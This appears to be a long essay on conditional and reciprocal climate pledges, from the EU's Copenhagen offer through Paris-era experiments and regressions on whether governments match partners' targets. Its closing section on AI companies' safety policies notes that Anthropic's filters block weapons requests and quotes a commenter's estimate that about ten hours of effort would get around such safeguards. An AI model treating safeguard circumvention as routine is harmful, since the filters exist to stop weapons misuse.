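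In October 2010, EU environment ministers agreed to keep examining the options. In June 2011, Poland, which generated almost 90 percent of its electricity from coal, insisted on keeping the EU's emissions cut at 20 percent. A diplomat quoted in AFP's *Poland blocks bolder EU climate emissions cut* (2011) said that everything was "frozen". Britain's minister, Chris Huhne, complained in a UK government statement that Poland was the only country unable to accept a compromise. The following year, as DW reported, Poland's environment minister argued that it was too soon to set targets for after 2020 because the United States and China had not yet agreed to curb their emissions. EU leaders had meant the condition to press foreign governments, but it mainly gave opponents within Europe an argument against deeper cuts.

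Outsiders had reason to doubt that the EU would withhold its extra cut, because its voters wanted climate action. The EU did formally withhold it by never adopting the 30 percent target. But the emissions of its 27 current members were 24 percent below 1990 levels in 2019 and 31 percent below in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Existing EU laws, cheaper renewables and weak economic growth had produced part of the extra cut before the pandemic. The pandemic caused the rest, so governments that had ignored the EU's offer still benefited from the full cut.

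### Other offers from the Copenhagen period

The UNFCCC's compilation contains several similar offers. In the table, all cuts are for 2020 and relative to 1990, except Australia's, which are relative to 2000.

| | Baseline | With conditions | Main condition concerning others | Target adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% | 30% | Comparable cuts by developed countries, adequate efforts by developing ones | 20% |
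| Australia | 5% | Up to 15%, or 25% | A global deal, with a stricter one required for 25% | 5% |
| Norway | 30% | 40% | Major emitters agree on cuts consistent with 2°C | 30% |
| New Zealand | None at first | 10–20% | A 2°C agreement with comparable efforts by developed countries | 5% |
| Switzerland | 20% | 30% | Same as the EU's | 20% |
| Russia | 15% | Up to 25% | Legally binding obligations for all major emitters | 25% |

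Australia set the most elaborate conditions. It would cut its emissions by up to 15 percent if major developing economies promised to restrain theirs substantially and advanced economies made commitments comparable to Australia's. It would cut them by 25 percent if the world agreed on a deal that could stabilise greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower. When the government presented the 25 percent offer in 2009, it said an ambitious outcome was "closer now than ever".

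Unlike the EU, Australia had something close to an independent judge of whether its conditions had been met, a statutory adviser called the Climate Change Authority. Its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) found that other countries had met the conditions for going beyond a 5 percent cut but not those for 25 percent. The Authority could not tell whether they had met the conditions for 15 percent, because some elements were marginal. It also thought a 5 percent target lagged behind those of comparable countries, and recommended 15 percent plus a few percentage points carried over from beating Australia's Kyoto target.

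The Australian Government ignored the Climate Change Authority's finding. Three months later, in its *Submission to the Ad-Hoc Working Group on the Durban Platform* (2014), it said it was "firmly committed" to 5 percent. An earlier government had called that figure a minimum. But Tony Abbott, who became prime minister in September 2013 after promising to repeal the carbon tax, said he would go no further without binding commitments from other countries. That condition was stricter than the one Australia had filed for going beyond 5 percent. The Authority later repeated its finding with newer evidence, again without effect. An advisory body like the Authority cannot make a government keep a promise it no longer wants to keep.

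Norway had a clearer reason for staying at its lower target of 30 percent. The pledges made at Copenhagen were too weak to keep warming below 2°C, so the major emitters had not met Norway's condition. Norway based its commitment for the Kyoto Protocol's second period (2013 to 2020) on the 30 percent target.

Another Norwegian condition came closer to working. In 2008, Norway's main parties agreed that the country would become carbon neutral by 2030 instead of 2050 if other rich countries took on large commitments in a global agreement. In June 2016, six months after the Paris conference, parliament voted for the 2030 date against the government's wishes. The promise was easier to make because Norway could pay for emissions cuts abroad instead of making them all at home.

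New Zealand attached five conditions to its offer, including effective rules for counting forests and access to a broad carbon market. If any one was unmet, it was free to do less, and in 2013 it settled for an unconditional 5 percent cut, half the lower end of its offer. Russia adopted its deeper target even though the major emitters had not accepted binding obligations. That target was easy to meet because the collapse of Soviet industry had already left Russia's emissions far more than 25 percent below 1990 levels. In these cases, the domestic cost of cutting emissions seems to explain the outcome better than other countries' actions do.

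Members of the Kyoto Protocol had agreed to revisit their targets by 2014. At a meeting that June, Third World Network reported, developing countries were deeply disappointed that rich countries still made higher targets conditional on action by others. The Australian government had argued a year earlier that a process involving only the countries with new Kyoto targets would not be meaningful, because they produced less than 14 percent of global emissions. Both complaints were reasonable, and together they left countries waiting for one another to act. Governments reached a global agreement in Paris in 2015, but the new pledges were mainly for the years after 2020, too late to revive the earlier offers.

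### The joint announcement by the United States and China

The most successful climate bargain of the period had no written condition. In November 2014, after months of secret talks, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' next targets together in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

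Neither promise formally depended on the other. But until the two presidents announced them, either could have withdrawn if the other's offer had been too weak. Because they announced together, neither had to go first and hope the other would follow. And because only two governments had to agree, they didn't need a general definition of comparable effort. Each president could decide whether the exchange was good enough, even though an American percentage cut and a Chinese peak year have no common unit.

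The deal also helped Obama at home. Opponents of climate policy had long argued that American cuts were pointless while China did nothing, and he could now reply that China had made a commitment too. The exchange's effect is less certain. The American target required emissions to fall about twice as fast after 2020 as before. China's pledged emissions peak may have required little beyond its existing plans, as Keohane and Oppenheimer's figures suggest.

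The arrangement made it easier to agree on promises but did nothing to enforce them. When Donald Trump abandoned the American target in 2017, China could have given up its own but had little to gain from that. Its leaders wanted cleaner air and a large solar industry regardless of American policy.

### Canada copies Washington

Canada has often based its emissions targets on those of the United States, its largest trading partner. At Kyoto, it accepted a cut of 6 percent, one point less than the American figure. In January 2010, it pledged to cut emissions to 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020, the same target as the United States, and said it would align its target with whatever American legislation finally required.

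Canada's policy was much easier to apply than the EU's condition. Canada had tied its target to one country's, with the same percentage and base year, so anybody could check whether the two matched. The policy also had an economic reason, since Canadian companies competing with American ones did not want higher energy costs.

But copying can lower a target as easily as raise it. Canada's previous target, 20 percent below 2006 emissions, was more demanding than its new pledge of 17 percent. The American climate bill that was supposed to determine Canada's final target then failed in the Senate. Canada kept the 17 percent target, but in 2020 its emissions were only about 9 percent below 2005, while American emissions were about 21 percent below.

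### The Paris threshold for entry into force

The Paris Agreement quickly met its threshold for taking effect, which was ratification by 55 parties accounting for 55 percent of global emissions. On the UN's list, China accounted for about 20 percent of emissions and the United States for about 18. Obama and Xi brought both countries in on 3 September 2016, raising the total from about 1 percent to 39. India ratified a month later. EU ministers, who did not want to be left out, agreed to ratify before all their national parliaments had finished, and the first EU filings took the total past 55 percent on 5 October. The Agreement took effect thirty days later, on 4 November, just before the American presidential election.

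The negotiators had also set the emissions threshold low enough that no single country could block the Agreement. Even without both China and the United States, the remaining countries accounted for 62 percent of emissions. The Kyoto Protocol was easier to block because it needed ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the United States alone accounted for 36 percent. Once the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which accounted for 17 percent. Russia ratified only in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

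A numerical trigger doesn't guarantee that an agreement will take effect quickly, however. The amendment creating the Kyoto Protocol's second period needed ratification by three quarters of the protocol's members. According to the European Union's *Submission on pre-2020 Ambition and Implementation* (2020), it was still one country short in September 2020, almost eight years into a period that ended that December. The EU had carried out its own commitments in the meantime. The amendment took effect on the last day of the period.

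The Paris threshold succeeded partly because ratifying required little of governments. They had to file plans that they wrote themselves and report on them. A similar threshold for actual emissions cuts would be harder to meet because of the cost of those cuts. The Paris threshold also applied only to the treaty's start, so the Agreement continues even if members leave and the remaining ones fall below 55 percent.

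### Reciprocal conditions after Paris

Explicit reciprocal conditions have become much less prominent since 2015. Aklin and colleagues count more than 120 countries whose plans depend on financial transfers or the ambition of others, but they don't separate the two, and most of the conditions concern support. The UNFCCC's 2023 survey of countries' plans listed the main factors on which conditional elements depended, including finance, technology, capacity-building, carbon markets and the absorptive capacity of ecosystems, but not other countries' cuts. This helps explain why Heitzig and colleagues describe most NDCs as unconditional, even though most governments ask for support somewhere in their plans.

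A few early plans referred to other countries' actions. In 2015, Russia said it would make its final decision after seeing the outcome of the negotiations and the pledges of other major emitters. India said that successfully carrying out its plan depended on an ambitious global agreement, including more help from developed countries. Both governments were keeping their options open, and neither specified what it would do if others fell short.

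In 2025, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia all filed plans for 2035 without making their targets depend on a stated cut by another country. However, Xi told a UN climate summit that meeting China's target would require "a supportive and open international environment", a vague condition that could include the absence of tariffs on Chinese solar panels. In late 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a 90 percent cut by 2040. Regular reviews will take account of European competitiveness and could lead to a change in the target. Because Europe's competitiveness depends partly on what its rivals do, the reviews could serve as something like an escape clause, but no particular foreign action triggers it.

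Explicit conditions may have become less common because countries no longer negotiate their targets before filing them. The offers made around Copenhagen were bids in a negotiation over a common treaty, but under the Paris Agreement there is no obvious moment to accept such a bid. Governments can still wait to see other countries' plans before filing their own, as India did in 2025, without writing down what would satisfy them.

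### What others did when the United States left

The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, which offers a test of whether other governments do less when a large partner stops cooperating. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017. The Agreement was already in force, and its rules barred countries from giving notice in the first three years, so he could not complete the exit until November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In January 2026, he also ordered the country to leave the UNFCCC itself.

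No other country left the Paris Agreement after the United States first announced its withdrawal, and Nicaragua and Syria joined within months. No government had followed the second US withdrawal by the time it took effect. Even Indonesia, whose climate envoy had publicly questioned staying in the Agreement, filed a new climate plan in October 2025.

Several important targets also became stronger:

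| | Original target for 2030 | Revised target for 2030 | Target for 2035, filed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (from 1990) | 40% | 55%, December 2020 | 66.25–72.5% |
| Japan (from 2013) | 26% | 46%, April 2021 | 60% |
| Canada (from 2005) | 30% | 40–45%, April 2021 | 45–50% |
| Australia (from 2005) | 26–28% | 43%, June 2022 | 62–70% |
| China | Carbon dioxide peak around 2030 | Peak before 2030, announced September 2020 | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak |

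The EU and China, which both had their own reasons to act, announced their stronger targets while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement or had just left it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments punish a defector by withdrawing their own pledges.

Japan and Canada, on the other hand, announced their increases in April 2021 at a summit that Biden had called to mark the American return. Biden's diplomats had been pressing allies for stronger targets and had just offered one themselves, a cut of 50 to 52 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. Australia was under the same pressure but did not raise its target until its government changed a year later. American participation may therefore help raise some countries' targets even if American withdrawal doesn't lower them.

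The 2035 targets are harder to interpret. They look stronger than the 2030 ones partly because governments have five more years to meet them. Canada added only five percentage points, although its official advisers had recommended at least ten. The lower end of the EU's range lies on a straight line from its 2030 target to net zero emissions in 2050, so it requires no faster progress than the EU had already promised. Analysts had hoped for a cut of about 30 percent from China. All three might have offered more if the United States had been an active partner, but domestic worries about jobs and energy prices could also explain their caution.

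China did keep one part of an earlier bargain with the United States. In a joint statement at Sunnylands, California, in November 2023, both countries said their 2035 climate plans would cover their whole economies and all greenhouse gases. China's earlier targets had mainly covered carbon dioxide, but its 2035 plan covered the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, even though Trump had by then abandoned the American plan.

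Other governments have mostly held their pledges or raised them modestly. But pledges are an incomplete measure, because a government can keep its target while weakening the policies meant to achieve it. In March 2025, for instance, Canada's government abolished the unpopular carbon charge on consumers without lowering its 2030 target.

The United States has had a more visible effect where it has actively opposed cooperation. In October 2025, governments were about to adopt a charge on emissions from international shipping. The Trump administration threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and members of the UN's shipping agency voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Keohane and Oppenheimer had expected that any real enforcement of climate promises would have to come through trade, but here a large country used trade threats to stop others from cooperating.

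## Evidence on whether people and governments match each other's pledges

The targets that governments announced as the United States left and rejoined the Paris Agreement are not conclusive evidence of whether governments respond to one another, because each government also had its own reasons. In an experiment, researchers can change what one side does, keep everything else the same and watch how the other side reacts. But the participants are students or survey respondents, who may behave differently from governments. Statistical comparisons of real targets avoid that problem, but make it much harder to tell what caused what.

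### Conditional cooperators and free riders

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game for money. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each player would end with 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything.

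The students first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. Then they filled in a table with how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so any entry could cost the student money. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A purely selfish player would have entered zero in every row.

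Thirteen of the 44 students did that. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of these matched the others exactly, and most of the rest tended to give somewhat less than the others' average. Six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

This shortfall compounds when people play repeatedly. Suppose three players each give 80 percent of what the rest of their group gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, they give 5.3 in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 1.5 in the fourth. Even if they matched the average exactly, their contributions would still fall from 10 to 6.7, then 4.4, then 3.0, because the free rider keeps pulling the average down. Fischbacher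 and colleagues suggest that this explains why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods games. Pledges under a ratchet that depended only on conditional cooperation could therefore fall over time.

Later experiments support the basic pattern. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was the most common behaviour and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did.

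But the same person may match others in one situation and not in another. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had people play eight versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. One player moved first and the other responded. Most second movers changed their strategy from one version to another, and few copied the first player's choice in all eight. A government that matches its neighbours on cheap measures might likewise stop matching them when cuts become expensive.

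### Does review raise contributions or only promises?

The Paris Agreement adds public pledges and a review to this kind of game. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested their effect. The paper's detailed results are slightly more favorable to review than the Inside Climate News summary, in which players gave barely more.

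In one experiment, 195 students in Magdeburg played in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen expensive chips worth 1 euro each. Each member of the group received 5 cents for every chip that any player contributed. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost 20 euros. Above 50 chips, the risk of losing the money fell steadily, reaching zero if the group contributed all 100 of its chips. The loss represented a climate catastrophe, though the instructions never mentioned the climate.

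A group had only 25 cheap chips, so it could not reduce the risk without using expensive ones. Above 50 chips, each additional chip lowered the risk by two percentage points, which was worth 40 cents to each player. Giving up an expensive chip cost a player 1 euro and returned 45 cents, but it brought the group as a whole 2.25 euros.

Each group first chose a target, and each player then announced a pledge. Neither was binding. The players then contributed in two stages and could see what the others had given in the first before deciding on the second. In three of the four versions of the game, they also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect how much money anyone received.

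In all four versions, players on average pledged less than their target required and gave less than they had pledged. Grading at the start or the end raised the targets players proposed by about 13 chips, from an average of about 79 without review. Their pledges rose along with the targets. But groups whose grading took place before or between the contributions did not give significantly more than groups without review.

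Grading at the end seemed to work better. Those groups gave 19 percent more, which lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. That would be valuable, but with only ten groups in each of the two versions, a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review may raise contributions slightly and that governments should combine it with other measures. Their experiment seems too small to rule out a moderately large benefit.

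The grades suggest that people notice broken promises. Before anyone had contributed, players who pledged more received better grades. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades. A government may therefore have reason to pledge less if it expects others to examine its results closely, and more if it expects attention only when it files its plan.

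Free riders had a large effect on the outcome. Of the eleven groups that contributed at least 75 chips, only one had a member who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.7 such members. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the difference partly to the other players, who reduced their own contributions after seeing that someone had given almost nothing.

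Pledge and review has done better in the laboratory when nothing takes effect until everyone agrees. Experimenters who tested a simplified version of Harstad's bargaining model found that the procedure made groups more efficient in every setting they tried, even without the uncertainty that the theory requires. They suggest that it lets conditional cooperators learn how cooperative their partners are without risk. A country that files an NDC does take a risk, because its plan doesn't lapse if other countries' plans turn out to be weak.

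### Conditional offers that a computer carries out

Players can also avoid the risk of giving alone by stating their conditions in advance. In the experiment by Reischmann and Oechssler, players chose their own thresholds and the computer worked out who had to pay. Groups using this rule contributed significantly more often than groups whose members simply decided whether to give. This held both when all players valued the public good equally and knew it, and when their valuations differed and were private.

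Oechssler and colleagues tested the two-offer version. When players had complete information, almost 80 percent of outcomes were Pareto efficient. Groups whose members could make only one offer gave less in the early rounds but later gave about as much as the others, so the second offer seems mainly to have helped players cooperate sooner.

In both experiments, the computer enforced players' promises, so someone who had promised to contribute if eight others did could not back out once those eight had contributed. People evidently use conditional offers well when promises are enforced this way, but countries that write conditions into their climate plans have no such guarantee.

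Without a guarantee, people sometimes respond to larger pledges by offering less themselves. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* had players represent countries with high and low emissions. Early, unconditional cooperation by the high emitters was important for dividing the cuts efficiently. But as one type of player offered larger cuts, the other tended to demand smaller cuts for itself. This may be because the players were bargaining over how to reach a global target, so any cut one side offered left less for the other to do. Negotiations over who should fill a fixed emissions gap could have the same effect.

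### Do conditional pledges persuade voters abroad?

Elected governments are more likely to match a foreign pledge if their voters want them to. A conditional pledge might persuade voters by showing that a better deal is available, or by making their own government look unambitious. Aklin and colleagues tested this in three survey experiments in October 2021, the week before the Glasgow climate conference. They questioned more than 10,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Britain, Germany, South Africa, India, China, Japan and Indonesia. Their introduction lists Turkey as an eleventh country, but their methods and results cover only these ten.

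In the first experiment, respondents read that countries would need to cut emissions by an average of 30 percent by 2030 to keep the planet safe, and said how large a cut their own country should promise. Later in the survey, they learned of a hypothetical pledge by another country and answered the question again. Aklin and colleagues set the foreign pledge in relation to each person's first answer. For somebody who had said 40 percent, the possible pledges and their average effects were as follows:

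| Foreign country's pledge | Effect on the cut respondents wanted at home, compared with a foreign pledge of 40% |
|---|---|
| 30% | Lower |
| 30%, plus 10 points if other countries agree to the same | Lower |
| 40% | – |
| 40%, plus 10 points if other countries agree to the same | No increase |
| 50% | Slightly higher |

The second and third pledges both add up to 40 percent if other countries act, yet respondents reacted less favourably to the conditional one. Adding a conditional 10 points to an unconditional 40 did not raise their ambition either. Only an unconditional pledge that went beyond what they already wanted raised it, and only slightly. Whether respondents considered the foreign country similar to their own made no consistent difference.

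The results exclude Germany, because a programming error kept respondents there from seeing all the pledges. Many people elsewhere may not have understood the condition. Aklin and colleagues also described a country that would cut emissions by 20 percent, plus another 10 if others acted, and asked how much it would cut if the others did not. Given a choice between 20 and 30 percent, 68 percent of respondents correctly chose 20. If everyone who was unsure guessed at random, only about 36 percent understood. The results were similar among those who answered correctly, but by the same calculation nearly half of them had guessed.

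The experiment also tested persuasion rather than bargaining. Respondents learned what another country had promised but were not asked whether they would accept a specific exchange, such as ten more points from China for ten more from their own country. Voters unmoved by a general offer might still support a deal like the one Obama and Xi announced in 2014.

### Conditional requests for money

The second experiment concerned pledges that depend on support. Respondents chose which of two hypothetical developing countries should have priority for financial and technical support. Each country promised an unconditional cut of between 0 and 50 percent, and some offered another 10 percentage points if they received support. The descriptions also varied in the country's income and who would monitor the agreement.

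Aklin and colleagues compared pledges with the same total, such as 30 percent regardless of support and 20 percent plus another 10 with support. At low levels of ambition, making the last 10 points conditional reduced people's willingness to help. It increased their willingness only when the unconditional part was large, which is rare among the developing countries that make such pledges. The pattern was similar across the main donor countries in the survey.

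A donor who wanted the largest possible cut would support the country with the conditional pledge, which needs help for its last 10 points, because the country that promises 30 percent regardless will make the whole cut without help. Respondents seem to have rewarded the unconditional promise as a sign of sincerity instead of asking what their money would change. This is awkward for governments that follow the usual advice to reserve conditions for measures they can't afford. If a government is too poor to afford most measures, an honest plan may look unambitious to the taxpayers it hopes will fund it.

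### What people want their own country to promise

In the third experiment, respondents chose between possible pledges for their own country. They had read that a 30 percent cut was necessary. For cuts up to roughly that size, they preferred unconditional pledges to partly conditional ones with the same total. For large cuts, making the last 10 percentage points depend on other countries raised support by about 5 percentage points. People in Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, whose governments had all made conditional pledges, had broadly the same preferences.

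Aklin and colleagues infer that conditions appeal mainly to voters at home, who are willing to do their country's share but don't want to make up for other countries. On this reading, the EU's conditional offer before Copenhagen was better suited to reassuring Europeans than to persuading Americans. The result may depend heavily on the 30 percent figure, though. Respondents who had read that 50 percent was necessary might have accepted a larger unconditional cut before asking others to join in.

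Conditional pledges might also influence people other than voters. Ministers, diplomats and industry groups follow climate negotiations much more closely than the public does, and a conditional offer could show them that a deal is possible. The surveys did not test this possibility.

### When voters follow other countries

Earlier surveys asked more broadly whether people want their country to do more or less when others do. In research that Aklin and colleagues summarise, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied opinion in 26 countries in 2014. They found that people wanted their country to do more when others did more, but found little sign that people wanted it to do less when others fell short. If so, voters help to strengthen pledges and resist weakening them.

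The new experiment's results only partly agree. Compared with a foreign pledge that matched their own view, an ambitious one raised what respondents wanted their own country to pledge, but an unambitious one lowered it. The drop need not reflect a wish to punish the other country, because people tend to move their answers towards a number they have just read, and no group answered the second question without first reading a foreign pledge.

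Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found stronger evidence of reciprocity. In their 2013 experiments, people were more willing to support a climate agreement when more countries joined it and when its members produced a larger share of global emissions. In later surveys with Elisabeth van Lieshout in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, people again cared about what other countries did, apparently mainly out of concern for fairness.

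These findings can be reconciled, because voters can like joint action and still be unimpressed by an offer of it. Bechtel and Scheve asked people to judge an agreement whose members had already joined, whereas Aklin and colleagues told their respondents about one country that might do more later. An agreement that covers most emissions offers a real benefit and shared costs, while a conditional pledge offers neither until another country accepts it.

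Attitudes also vary between and within countries. Other surveys cited by Aklin and colleagues found that reciprocity mattered to people in Norway and Sweden but much less to North Americans. One comparison of the United States and China found conditional cooperators among American adults, but virtually none among American students or Chinese respondents. These differences are a reason for caution about the student experiments and about any general claim about how voters behave.

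### Three explanations for weak climate policy

Researchers disagree about why governments do too little, and each of their main explanations implies something different about how governments respond to one another.

The traditional explanation is free riding. A government may even have a reason to weaken its own policies when its trading partners adopt strict ones, because its steelmakers and chemical companies can then undercut their foreign competitors.

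The second explanation is conditional cooperation, in which governments would do more but are afraid to act alone. When they see partners they trust make serious commitments, they feel safe enough to strengthen their own, and an agreement with repeated rounds of pledges gives them the opportunity.

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, two of the three researchers behind the 2021 survey, proposed a third explanation in 2020, that the decisive conflict is within countries. Fossil fuel companies, their suppliers and the towns that depend on them stand to lose from climate policy, so they lobby against it, and the companies threaten to move elsewhere. People vulnerable to climate change and companies that sell clean technology have reason to support it. In their view, policy depends on which side has more influence over the government, and neither side cares much about what other countries do.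 For example, a coal company facing closure will oppose the policy even if every other country closes its coal mines too.

| Explanation | Main obstacle | What a government does when its partners set strong targets |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Each country bears the cost and shares the benefit | Nothing, or weakens its own target |
| Conditional cooperation | Fear of acting alone | Strengthens its own target |
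| Domestic conflict | Powerful groups that would lose from climate policy | Nothing |

Low ambition is poor evidence for any of these, because all three can explain it. Changes in ambition are more informative. Governments were due to update the targets they had announced for Paris in 2015 at the Glasgow conference in 2021, so it was possible to check whether they had followed their partners.

### What 112 governments did between 2015 and 2021

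In *From gridlock to ratchet* (2025), Rowan compared the two rounds of targets. About 160 countries filed new plans before Glasgow, and 112 had targets in both rounds that he could quantify. He converted each target into a percentage change in emissions from 2010 because governments had used many different formats and base years.

Of these 112 countries, 73 strengthened their targets, 9 kept them the same and 30 weakened them. The median change was 14 percentage points among countries that strengthened their targets and 40 points among those that weakened them, usually by allowing a larger rise in emissions. As a result, the median target went from a 3.5 percent cut to a 16.3 percent cut, while the simple average hardly changed. These figures count a small country the same as China, so they describe how governments behaved, not what happened to global emissions.

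Rowan then used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with another while holding others constant. It has the form

2021 target = a + b × own 2015 target + θ × partners' average 2015 target

where θ (theta) shows whether governments followed their partners. A positive θ means that countries whose partners had set strong targets in 2015 went on to set stronger ones themselves in 2021. A negative θ suggests free riding, and a θ close to zero suggests that governments ignored one another. Including each country's own 2015 target allows for lasting differences between countries, such as wealth or dependence on coal, so far as these had already shaped the first target.

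A country's larger trading partners count for more in the average of its partners' pledges. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's trade is with a partner that promised a 30 percent cut, and the other 40 percent is with one that promised a 10 percent cut. The weighted average is 22 percent. If the larger partner had promised 35 percent, the average would have been 25 percent.

With these trade weights, Rowan estimated θ at 1.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.40 to 1.63. When a country's trading partners had promised three points more on average, the country tended to promise about three points more in 2021 than its own first target would suggest. The result was similar when he counted only trade in steel, cement, chemicals and other energy-intensive goods, where foreign competition should matter most. He found no sign that governments had weakened their targets to take advantage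 of stricter partners.

### Trading partners or fellow members?

Countries that trade a lot with each other also tend to belong to the same international organisations. Rowan therefore calculated a second average that gave more weight to partners sharing more memberships with the country. This measure also predicted stronger targets. When he included both averages in the same regression, the estimate for trade fell from 1.01 to 0.41 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while the estimate for shared memberships remained clearly positive, at 3.26.

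The estimate for shared membership is larger partly because membership-weighted averages differ very little between countries. Most countries share many memberships with most others, so a one-point difference in this average is large. A fairer comparison uses a typical difference between countries, which is about 4 points for the membership average and 16 for the trade average. The regression then predicts a target about 14 points stronger for membership and 6 points stronger for trade. The result for shared membership is still larger, but by much less than in the raw estimates.

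Rowan thinks governments that work together on many issues learn whose promises they can trust. Their diplomats meet often, can ask awkward questions about progress, and have other business that would suffer if one side broke a promise. This resembles Keohane's diffuse reciprocity. It would also explain why a general offer from a distant government achieves so little.

With this measure, however, the link weakens as a country joins more organisations, and disappears for those with the most memberships. This is odd, because if organisations build trust, one might expect the best-connected governments to respond more. Rowan also found no link when he let the total number of memberships count instead of adjusting for it.

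### Did governments really follow each other?

Countries that join the same organisations are often alike in other ways. Many European governments have similar voters and industries, and access to the same cheap wind turbines. If public concern about the climate rose across Europe after 2015, these governments would all have strengthened their targets at about the same time, even if none had paid attention to the others. The regression would still show a positive θ, because their partners' initial targets were fairly strong.

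Rowan tried to rule this out by allowing for differences between world regions. The estimate for shared memberships stayed positive and grew, but became much less precise. When the regression also included trade, the membership estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trade estimate fell to about zero.

He also calculated that a hidden common cause would have to explain about 19 percent of the remaining variation in both the 2021 targets and the partners' average to eliminate the estimate for shared memberships entirely. That is reassuring, but a hidden cause that explained only about 2 percent of each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Rising public concern in rich democracies, for example, could plausibly explain that much.

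The evidence on trade has also shifted. Aklin and colleagues cite an earlier, 2022 version of Rowan's research, in which governments became more ambitious when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners announced stronger pledges. In the published study, trading partners' pledges mattered, at least until Rowan accounted for shared memberships, but the number of climate laws they had passed made no statistically significant difference. A result that changes this much between versions probably depends on choices about data and method that could reasonably have been made differently.

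The order in which governments filed their plans offers some independent evidence. Countries that traded heavily with the EU were especially likely to file between October 2020 and March 2021, after the EU had announced its new goal but before the United States filed its own. Countries that traded heavily with the United States were not especially likely to file after the United States did. Rowan suggests they may have doubted whether American policy would last. But the UN's extended deadline fell in December 2020, so some of the EU's trading partners may have just been more punctual.

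### Stronger targets on paper

A target can also become stronger without requiring a government to do more. Many developing countries promise cuts relative to business as usual, so their targets depend on a forecast. The developing countries that strengthened their targets had assumed in 2015 that emissions would otherwise grow by 3.5 percent a year. In their new plans they assumed 1.7 percent, which lowered the promised level of emissions even if the percentage cut stayed the same. Countries that weakened their targets raised their growth forecasts from 2.1 to 4.2 percent a year, although developing countries' emissions had grown by only about 2.4 percent a year before Paris. Rowan considers these higher forecasts unrealistic and thinks they conceal a lack of effort.

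More importantly, a government that intends to free ride can still copy its partners' targets and then miss them. Rowan's results are therefore evidence against the idea that governments ignore each other when they make promises, but much weaker evidence about whether they would make real sacrifices for each other's sake. Barrett and Dannenberg's players also raised their targets and pledges much more reliably than their contributions. Houskeeper found that, up to 2022, countries with stricter promises had not cut emissions noticeably more than others.

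The explanations based on domestic conflict and conditional cooperation may both be partly right. Rowan points out that a steel company might drop its opposition to a carbon price if its foreign competitors had to pay one too, whereas a coal company would not. Other countries' actions could therefore change the balance of power at home, especially in industries that compete abroad and can survive without fossil fuels. That would help explain why governments respond to one another on some policies but not others.

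The plans for 2035 would be a harder test. Perry World House's *Climate Cooperation in Transition* (2025) described a "leadership, finance, and ambition vacuum" left by late 2025 by the American withdrawal and the dismantling of American development aid. If governments follow their closest partners, those with the strongest ties to the United States should have raised their ambition less than those with the strongest ties to the EU. Canada's small increase fits that prediction, but it is only one case, and nobody seems to have published a comparable regression on the new pledges yet.

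## Clauses about competitors in AI companies' safety policies

Governments have mostly stopped making their climate targets depend on other countries' cuts, but several AI companies have written clauses about competitors into their safety policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has revised its clauses several times and explained its reasons at length, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best place to see how such clauses work.

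### If-then commitments and clauses about rivals

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, which depended only on what its own models could do. Once a model became dangerous enough, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), after the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs.

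Such a commitment can change what a company does. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and that a public goal made it harder for any of them to refuse. A commenter on his post estimated that about ten hours of effort would still get around the safeguards on almost any model.

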